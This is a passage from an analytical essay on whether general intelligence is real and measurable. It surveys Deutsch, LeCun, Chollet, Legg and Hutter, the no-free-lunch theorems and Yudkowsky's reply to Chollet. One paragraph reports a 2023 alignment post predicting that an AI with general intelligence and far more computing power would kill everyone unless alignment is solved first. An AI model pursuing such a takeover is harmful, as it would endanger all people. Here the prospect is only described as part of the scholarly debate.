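A computer can generate this sequence by running p and reversing each answer. But p gets every digit wrong, no matter how much time, memory and data it has.

If a computer program could imitate a human mind exactly, the same method would produce a sequence that that mind could never learn to predict. This hardly matters in practice, since we would have to design the sequence to defeat one particular learner. But it means that Hassabis can't use Turing's mathematics to show that a human mind can learn anything. He needs evidence that people learn well in the world they live in, and his remark about science and aircraft is better evidence for that than his comparison with Turing machines.

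His own opinion of present AI also implies that universality is not enough for human-level AGI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a month after he put foundation models and brains in the same class, he said that AI systems were "nowhere near" that level, as Fortune (2026) reported. Later that year, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads DeepMind's Gemini program, named learning from experience and producing real breakthroughs as missing abilities, according to The Decoder. Vinyals added that he would probably have called the models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier.

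### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch agrees that universality alone does not make a mind. He told Sana that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equal as hardware and differ only in their programs. He said that the kind of program that would make a computer an AGI is still a mystery, even in principle.

Deutsch thinks people already have a program of this kind, and he makes a stronger claim for it than Hassabis does. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, by guessing at explanations and criticising them. He values explanations that are hard to alter without spoiling them. One example is the tilt of the Earth's axis, which explains the seasons and also why Australia has summer when Europe has winter. A myth that attributes the seasons to a sad goddess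 would explain them just as well if she were replaced with an angry god.

Deutsch thinks universality arrives suddenly, in what he calls a "jump to universality". Writing is one of his examples. A script with a sign for each word can't write a new word until someone invents a sign for it, however many signs it already has. An alphabet of a few dozen letters can write every word in the language, including words that do not exist yet. A Times Higher Education review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* says he also considers the discovery in the 1930s that one machine could do any computational task a seminal jump. He thinks human minds made a jump too, and that no mind can be more universal because human minds can already explain everything.

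When the interviewers asked how such small brains could understand anything at all, Deutsch answered that pencil and paper, or a computer, solve that problem. He compared the idea of a realm forever closed to us to the belief that supernatural people live on Mount Olympus, where humans can't go.

This comparison is unfair, because a limit on human understanding would not have to be supernatural. A dog can't learn algebra because of the limits of its brain. Deutsch would say that humans are explainers and dogs are not, but he has to establish that claim. Physics may allow a computer to imitate any process in nature, but a person might still be unable to find or grasp an explanation of the process. Fourmilab's review of the book includes our own "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools that might help us explain everything, but an explanation that only they could understand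 would be beyond us.

Deutsch has a better answer to the argument that evolution made us specialists. He thinks creativity evolved to help people acquire one another's culture, a view he calls "rather heterodox". An ape can copy a simple movement, but anyone who wants to copy a complicated activity has to guess what it is for. He says that for hundreds of thousands of years people used this ability almost entirely to work out what others were doing and wanted, and hardly ever to invent things like a better way to make a campfire. If he is right, evolution prepared us for one task that happened to need a very general ability. Even if he is wrong about the history, Kelly and LeCun still need to show that an ability that evolved for survival is useful only for survival.

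Differences between people are harder for Deutsch to explain. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast told him that 21–24% of Americans in a national survey had the lowest level of literacy, which meant they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch's theory implies that these people could explain quantum computing, given enough time, tools and interest, unless their brains differ physically in some important way. That might be true, but it is very hard to test, because whenever someone fails to understand something, a defender of the theory can say that they needed more time or interest.

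### General or not, with nothing in between

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 forum post on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), also treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. According to the post, humans have it.

The post supports this with two analogies. A system that falls just short of Turing completeness can't compute everything a universal system can, and a few reasonable requirements on how to weigh evidence lead to a single set of rules, the rules of probability. These examples show that some important properties have a sharp boundary or only one correct form, but not that general intelligence is one of them.

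The post also says that a small brain could understand a complicated world by treating many details as one thing, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Each new thing has its own rules. The rules of storytelling, for example, have little to do with those of grammar, yet people learn both. The post argues that any mind must be able to simplify in this way, even in situations it has never met, because it is smaller than the world around it.

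The ability to simplify is a better reply to LeCun than endless paper, because people do simplify within the limits of their memory and time. A chess player can notice that a king is badly protected without examining a million positions. But a program that does examine them will usually win, so simplifying saves effort but leads to some mistakes. People also have this ability to different degrees. A master recognizes a familiar pattern in what a beginner sees as separate pieces.

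### Two predictions about AI

The post predicts that an AI's abilities will rise sharply once it acquires general intelligence. The rise might not be immediate, just as modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations. But an AI could receive far more computing power than a brain has, and the post predicts that it will kill everyone unless its makers have first solved alignment.

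The author argued that language models did not have general intelligence and would not get it by growing larger. In one example, a model reads that the invented word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and correctly adds 3 to it. The author suggested that training had already given the model blanks for a variable's name and value, so it only had to fill them in. It might do philosophy in the same way, with blanks for much more abstract things, but it could not create a new kind of blank for itself.

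The author admitted that this would be difficult to check from outside, because a model with a very large stock of ready-made ideas behaves much like one that can create them. This is also a problem for the prediction, because if a system just below the boundary can do nearly everything that a system just above it can, crossing the boundary need not cause a sharp rise in ability. A pocket calculator is much more useful in a shop than Minsky's machine, even though only Minsky's machine is universal.

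Deutsch thinks that each AGI would be a person with a person's rights, and would own the computer it runs on. He expects AGIs to help us in the way that more people would. An AGI with a fast computer would think faster, but people can use fast computers too.

Both forecasts assume that a mind is either general or not. They differ because Deutsch thinks tools can make up for a lack of speed or memory, while the post treats extra computing power as enough to put one general mind far ahead of another. If the post is right, LeCun has good reason to care more about efficiency than about what a mind could do with unlimited time.

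Deutsch likes language models and thinks he writes perhaps twice as fast with them. But he told Sana that they are "nothing like" an AGI and that their direction is "almost the opposite". Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a set of notes on an earlier talk, records him as saying that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. For Deutsch, the difference is whether a mind can choose its own aims. Adding 357 and 753 has a fixed goal, he says, but a gardener works out what the garden should be while working on it. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

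In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a possible exception, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. The model could also explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. In the Sana interview, however, he said the sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not anything in the machine. His answer to Altman is easier to use because it describes something a machine could do. But no human has worked out quantum gravity, so a machine could fail this test and still be as general as any person.

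## The view that generality comes in degrees

Some think general intelligence comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that every mind is narrow in some ways and general to some degree. David Deutsch and the 2023 alignment post instead treat general intelligence as something a mind either has or lacks. LeCun's view is also all or nothing, since he thinks no mind has it.

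### From simple creatures to perfect ones

The two philosophers define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Even the simplest thing that uses information in this way will achieve some goal in some environment, and no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment. Everything that thinks is therefore general to some degree, but not completely.

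Human abilities are limited too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost all our plans would fail in interstellar space, in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They also ask why the standard for general intelligence should be human, when apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at some human skills, such as spelling.

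This argument shows that a mind need not succeed at everything to be general, but that succeeding at some things is not enough. It does not rule out a sharp change between these extremes. Water can have a wide range of temperatures, yet it boils at a particular one, and Deutsch could say that minds change just as suddenly when they become able to explain things. But he would have to show where the change happens, because we cannot find it by looking at the range of things a mind succeeds at.

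Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that generality varies along a huge number of dimensions. A researcher might list every type of task, weight each by importance, test a machine on all of them and score its general intelligence at 3.56. Another researcher could draw up an equally sensible list and get a very different number. Each has to decide, for example, whether to include vision alongside verbal puzzles. The two abilities may have little in common, but a list without vision would ignore a large part of what human brains do.

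A single number leaves out less about a mind's abilities when those abilities are closely correlated. People's test scores have a common factor, so a person's score on one test helps predict their scores on others, whereas a pocket calculator's score in arithmetic doesn't help predict its vocabulary.

### Strange intelligence

The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some things and do worse than ordinary adults at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar if it resembles ours in what it does or how it works inside, and strange if it does not. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have met, because it has no body to feed and shares no evolutionary history with us.

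A strange intelligence can be expected to make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that no person notices. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which suggests that the programs are responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool almost everyone, though nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

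People who hold this view are also wary of impressive results. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but even if doing well on such puzzles indicates wider abilities in people, it may not in a machine, which could be good at the puzzles and poor at much else.

Their warning about errors applies to one failure or a few. If a machine fails at a third of the ordinary jobs people give it, calling the failures strange does not make it any broader. One kind of error can also matter more than breadth. A hospital choosing a program to calculate drug doses would care a great deal about a rare, bizarre mistake, however many other things the program could do.

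### A sum over every environment

Long before this paper, Legg and Hutter had tried to find a single number that did not depend on any culture or species. Their measure of universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. Each μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Υ is the agent's overall score.

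In one of their environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb up for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom and earn less than one that looks two steps ahead.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The same principle is why most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 rather than 58.

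Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, but testers could estimate it by trying the agent in randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to turn the definition into a practical test.

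A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A description of chess might take thousands of bits on one machine and only a few on another that has the rules built in. Switching machines changes any length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

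Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect could be. They proved that any behaviour a program can carry out, including doing nothing, will score almost as high as possible on some reference machine. For example, an agent that does nothing is favoured by a reference machine on which an environment that punishes any action with zero reward forever has such a short description that it outweighs nearly everything else. They concluded that scores on the measure are "entirely subjective".

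Leike and Hutter called the machines in their proofs unnatural, and few people would choose one in good faith. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring it to be simple by the standards of another machine would leave us to choose that other machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

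### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that general intelligence is a spectrum and that we can measure it only over a chosen range of tasks. He thinks an absolute scale is the wrong goal. For now he would choose a range of tasks that matter to people, because those are the only ones we know how to assess.

Chollet compares minds with bodies. Human bodies evolved for running on the African savanna, yet people climb Everest, play basketball and swim across lakes. The same bodies would be useless on the surface of Venus. He says we can call human physical abilities general, "but only in a limited sense", and he thinks the same is true of human thinking. He finds it remarkable that both kinds of ability extend so far beyond the tasks that shaped them.

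Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A chess grandmaster was not born knowing chess, so the skill is evidence of an ability to learn. A chess program's skill might come from its programmers' knowledge or from millions of practice games. In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

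Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches after training. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution for new situations differs from the simplest one that works in training. Priors are the useful information the system has at the start, and experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. The full formula also accounts for the different courses of training a system might have, and averages the results over all the chosen tasks.

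Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first system started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The second started with priors of 0.4 and needed experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. They would get the same mark on an ordinary exam, but by Chollet's formula the first is three times as intelligent on this task.

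These quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. Chollet therefore also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge that people seem to have from birth, such as that objects persist and that small groups of things can be counted. This makes comparisons between people and machines fairer but narrows the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper, warns that ARC may measure skill at one class of puzzle and notes that the designers have considerable control over which puzzles appear.

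### Separating breadth from ability

An assistant that could do a thousand easy tasks but no difficult ones would be broad but not very capable. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed separate measures of generality and capability in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty. Raising that level makes the agent more capable without making it more general.

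To apply the measures, a tester arranges tasks by difficulty, h, and records the proportion of successes at each level, ψ(h). The results form a curve, which usually falls as the tasks get harder. The calculation is:

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve
- spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)
- generality: Γ = 1/S

Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 4. An agent that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 2 and fails at everything harder has a capability of 2 and a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that succeeds half the time at every level also has a capability of 2, but its spread is 2 and its generality is only 0.5. Knowing how hard a task is lets us predict whether the first agent will succeed, but doesn't help us predict whether the second will.

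Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. By their measure, the agent that fails two tasks completely is more general than the one that gets part of every task right, even though the latter seems more general. The agent that fails two tasks fails mainly at hard problems, while the other gets every problem in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

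They also tested 48 people and 12 simple programs on puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some hard series that fit those patterns but missed easy series that didn't. The more capable people also tended to be more general. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated. Neither result fits a simple trade-off in which greater ability means less breadth, though each test covered only one kind of puzzle.

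The measure avoids weighting subjects against one another, but someone still has to decide what counts as difficult. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify species of iris from the sizes of their petals and sepals. They used two reasonable measures of how hard each flower was to classify, and a different program was the most general under each.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure how general AI models are instead of asking how intelligent they are. They define generality as a model's average performance over a task distribution, which is a set of tasks with a probability for each. But they argue that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average might differ in where they fail, one only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. To tell such models apart, they also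 measure the spread of performance across tasks.

### Scales with a few levels

In 2023 Google DeepMind presented a simpler scale, Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI, which rates systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) defines performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the scale as a first step towards measuring progress.

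Performance has six levels. Level 0 is no AI and level 1 is "emerging". Above these, a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system has to reach the required percentile on most tasks, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow virtuoso system.

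This scale has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a version with a third category, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality into several levels.

Such scales are easier to use than an infinite sum, but they leave out a lot. If "most" means more than half, a system could be a virtuoso at 60% of tasks and hopeless at the rest, and still count as a general virtuoso.

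### Two agents and five tasks

Imagine two household robots, an all-rounder and a specialist, that both score an average of 60 out of 100 on five tasks.

| Task | All-rounder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 95 |
| Bookkeeping | 60 | 95 |
| Chess | 55 | 90 |
| Cooking | 60 | 10 |
| First aid | 60 | 10 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

The all-rounder's scores are all within 5 points of its average, while the specialist's are as much as 50 points away. A buyer who wants help with a small business might weight translation and bookkeeping at 35% each and the other tasks at 10% each. The specialist's weighted average is then 77.5 and the all-rounder's is 61.25. Someone who wants help caring for an elderly parent might put the 35% weights on cooking and first aid instead, which would give the all-rounder 60 and the specialist 35.

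Giving every task equal weight doesn't avoid the choice, because the result depends on what counts as one task. If the tester divides cooking into baking, frying and boiling, and each robot keeps its cooking score on all three, the all-rounder still averages 60 but the specialist falls to about 46. Counting successes has a similar problem, because the result depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, the all-rounder passes all five original tasks and the specialist passes three, but at 80 the all-rounder passes none and the specialist still passes three.

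Majumdar proves a more general version of this point, that no definition of AGI can be independent of a task distribution. He also shows that a tiny change in the distribution can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Suppose a definition requires success at 95% of tasks and a machine achieves exactly that. If the tasks it fails at become slightly more common, it no longer qualifies. Its average score would hardly change, because moving 1% of the weight can change an average by at most one percentage point. This is a good reason to report how general a system is, rather than whether it is an AGI.

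### Whether chosen weights can measure anything

We can measure something real even if the answer depends on weights that somebody chose. Governments, for example, measure inflation with a chosen basket of goods. A family that drives everywhere and a family with no car can face different rates of inflation in the same year, and both rates are real. Likewise, the specialist robot really is better for the small business and worse for the elderly parent, but we can't say which robot is better without a purpose in mind.

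The critic is right to distrust a score reported without its weights, especially if the person who chose them already knew the results. Leike and Hutter show that someone could choose weights that make even an agent that does nothing score well. But nobody has a reason to use those weights, so the example does not show that all weights are equally good. Some comparisons hardly depend on the weights, such as when one agent beats another at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who think any single scale is arbitrary, still call chess machines narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

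### Whether an ability can be general and limited

Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's phrase about limited generality a contradiction. It would be one if "general" worked like "empty", since a glass with a little water in it is not empty. A single task that people can't learn would then be enough to prove LeCun right. But "general" could also work like "tall", which we apply to people who are much shorter than a house. Goertzel used it this way when he called some systems more general than others.

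The strict reading would also make the word "general" nearly useless, since it would apply to no mind that could exist. Goldfeder and colleagues need a measure that comes in degrees too, because they want to judge AI partly by how wide a range of tasks it can learn. They could, however, call that range "breadth" instead of using a word they dislike.

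## What the no-free-lunch theorem and counting arguments prove

Chollet, LeCun, and Goldfeder and colleagues all argue against general intelligence by citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns how well a method does on average over all possible problems. LeCun also counts the functions a brain could compute. The mathematics is correct in both cases and rules out a mind that succeeds at every possible problem. But neither argument shows how broad a mind can be in the world we live in.

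### Why all search methods tie

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared methods of searching for a good solution. Imagine a courier who wants a short route and has a finite number to choose from. A function, f, gives the length of each route. The courier's method, a, tries m different routes and can use the lengths found so far to choose the next one. Call the resulting list of lengths d. Then for any two methods, a₁ and a₂:

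Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible f

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces the list d after m tries. The two sides are equal for every list, so all methods do equally well on average when judged by the route lengths they find, and a courier who picks routes at random does as well on average as one with a clever plan.

The sum includes each function once, which treats all problems as equally likely, and the result depends on this condition. For example, Wolpert pointed out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that, over all possible landscapes, a search for the lowest point that goes downhill loses to one that goes uphill as often as it wins. Going downhill seems the better way to find the bottom of a valley, but in most of those landscapes the height at one point has nothing to do with the height a step away,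 so they contain nothing we would call a valley.

Wolpert had proved a similar theorem about learning from examples in 1996. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that past experience gives us no reason to draw conclusions about anything we haven't experienced.

### Three mushrooms

Suppose red, brown and white mushrooms grow in a wood, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible woods. A forager learns whether the red and brown ones are safe and has to guess about the white ones. She could guess that white mushrooms are like brown ones, or that they are the opposite.

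| Red | Brown | White | "Same as brown" | "Opposite of brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
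| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight woods, and no other rule would do better. If the forager learns that red and brown mushrooms are both safe, she must be in one of the first two woods. These differ only in whether the white mushroom is safe, so any guess she makes about it will be right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three possible findings about red and brown mushrooms.

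Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general formula in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are n inputs with k possible labels each, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit those examples. For any input the learner hasn't seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible label. In one of their examples, both inputs and labels run from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the evidence, and only one in nineteen of them maps 0 to 0.

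Ebtekar and his co-authors show that the past success of simple guesses is no reason to expect them to keep working if all histories are equally likely. Even if the forager has visited a thousand woods in which white mushrooms matched brown ones, the history in which the next wood breaks the pattern is exactly as likely as the one in which the pattern continues.

### When all problems are not equally likely

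We do not seem to live in such a world. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe what it takes for all methods to tie on a limited set of equally likely problems. The set must be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling which solution gets which score in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set.

Closure under permutation is a demanding condition. We can treat a photograph as a function that gives the brightness at each position, and shuffling the positions in a photograph of a dog produces grey static. An album closed under permutation would have to contain every such shuffle of every photograph in it, so almost all of it would be static. Igel and Toussaint note that very few sets of problems meet the condition, and that the sets that matter in practice probably don't. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the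 continuum* (2014) similarly concludes that the theorem fails for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

The theorem is still useful. Wolpert warns that knowing real problems are not equally likely does not by itself tell us which method to use. Problems can be unequally likely in many ways, and if we average over all of them, the methods tie again. Anyone who wants to beat chance has to know something about how the world is arranged, or make a lucky assumption about it. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, a later paper by Wolpert and Macready, draws the practical lesson that a searcher needs to use knowledge of the particular problem.

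### What critics of general intelligence take from the theorem

Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argued against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people would start a rapid loop in which each AI designs a better one. One of his reasons was that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, since no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He added that humans are specialised in being human, just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus.

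The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the theorem trivial and called using it to show the limits of AI "not a promising sign". Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, agreed with parts of the essay but rejected its title and disputed Chollet's claim that science progresses at a steady rate.

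Some researchers take the theorem more seriously than Aaronson does. In *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest that many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorem. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that one method is best for everything.

But the theorem can't support Chollet's contrast between general and specialised minds. If all problems count equally, a person, a chimpanzee and a tossed coin do equally well on average, so this average can't show which is broader. Yudkowsky asks why an argument against superhuman general intelligence wouldn't also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees.

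Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They are right that no machine could do all of those tasks well. They then restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those.

The energy argument differs from the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't depend on energy and would apply even to a machine with an unlimited supply. Each task's share of energy falls to zero only if the system divides its energy equally. If it spent half on the most common task, a quarter on the next and so on, every task would get some. The argument also assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with others, but learning to read helps a child with cookery, law and nearly everything else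 taught from books. Experiments are needed to measure how much trained AI systems gain or lose from combining tasks.

### Four ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky's main reply to Chollet was a series of increasingly general rules for predicting a coin that may not be fair.

The first rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. That is right for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but the rule's predictions for any other coin never improve.

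The second is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by assuming that the coin has some fixed chance of heads, and that every value of that chance is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives:

probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67%. After a couple of hundred flips of the 73% coin, the rule's estimate would be close to the right answer, and it would do just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

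The third predictor is a person. If the coin keeps repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule eventually gives every flip about a one-third chance of heads. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty.

The last is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could generate the flips. It gives more weight to shorter programs, much as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments. As flips come in, programs that predicted them badly lose influence. No computer can run this method exactly, but it would eventually learn any sequence that a short program can produce. For example, it would learn the binary digits of pi, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, even though they would look random to almost anyone.

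| Predictor | 73% heads | 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Binary digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | yes | no | no | no |
| Laplace's rule | yes | yes | no | no |
| A person | roughly | roughly | yes | no |
| Solomonoff induction | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table shows which predictors eventually do well on each sequence. Each predictor can learn more kinds of sequence than the one above it and loses little of what that one could do. We can therefore call one more general than another without deciding how much each sequence matters. The order isn't perfect, since Laplace's rule may estimate a probability of 73% more accurately than a person without a pencil does, and Yudkowsky calls the order informal.

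If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, all four predictors would guess right half the time, so none would be better than the others. A thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. But in our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably do so again, because something is making it land that way. Yudkowsky argues that such regularities also let people work on the Moon, where induction from past experience still works and an electron has the same charge as on Earth. He accepts that humans would fail in a universe without them, so he claims only that human intelligence is very broad in this one.

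### How little generality can cost

A simple calculation that Ebtekar and colleagues use shows that a predictor can gain breadth with only a tiny loss elsewhere. The order of the four predictors would matter less if each gain meant a large loss.

Suppose we penalise a predictor by log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. Something it was sure of costs nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. Now combine several predictors into one by giving each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The combination gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a predictor with weight w gives it. It follows that:

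total penalty of the combination ≤ total penalty of any one member + log₂(1/w)

If we combine 1,024 specialists with equal weights, the combination's total penalty is at most 10 bits more than the best specialist's, however long the sequence. Over a million flips of the 73% coin, the specialist for that coin would have a penalty of about 841,000 bits. The combination's penalty would be at most 10 bits higher, even though it has no advance information about which coin is being flipped. If one of the 1,024 specialists always predicts fifty-fifty, the combination is also within 10 bits of the best possible average penalty in a world with no patterns. Yudkowsky grants that this generality may add some penalty, but argues that it is small.

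The larger drawback is the computing required, because the combination has to run all 1,024 predictors. Solomonoff induction combines infinitely many, which is one way to see why nobody can run it. Ebtekar and his co-authors say there is a trade-off between learning from few examples and learning quickly, and they leave it for others to analyse. This trade-off supports LeCun's emphasis on efficiency, but it is a limit on computing, which the no-free-lunch theorem does not address.

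Solomonoff induction also has to measure program length in some language, and the choice of language can change the results completely, as Leike and Hutter showed for the intelligence measure. Ebtekar's team propose letting the method consult everything the learner already knows or can look up. For example, someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* needs only the title to find the text, but someone with no access to the play would need all of it written out. They prove that a rival method can do much better than this version only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. The proof doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because no method predicts well in a world without patterns.

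### LeCun's count

LeCun has another argument, which does not use the theorem. He sketched it in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, calling it "a quasi-mathematical demonstration", and gave a fuller version on X in December 2025, in reply to Hassabis.

The optic nerve connects the eye to the brain through about a million fibres. LeCun treats each fibre as either on or off, and a visual task as a yes-or-no question about the pattern they form, such as whether it shows a cat. Two fibres can form 4 patterns, and the answer for each pattern can be yes or no, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. A million fibres can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks.

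LeCun then estimates how many of these tasks a brain could do. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. If 32 bits are enough to describe each synapse, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all, so a brain can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states. Even if a brain could do a different task in each state, brains could do only an infinitesimal share of the possible tasks. LeCun concludes that humans are extremely specialised.

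The arithmetic is right, and allowing brains some mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion much. A typical function's answers are as disorderly as coin flips, so any particular brain would get about half of them wrong.

But by the same count, every possible computer is specialised. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that stored one bit on each of them could be in at most 2^(10⁸⁰) states, an infinitesimal share of the 2^(2^1,000,000) yes-or-no tasks on a million fibres. A machine needs at least 2ⁿ bits to be able to do every yes-or-no task on n fibres, so this computer could manage at most 265 fibres. That is enough for a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 squares, but by LeCun's test the computer would count as specialised if the picture were 17 by 17.

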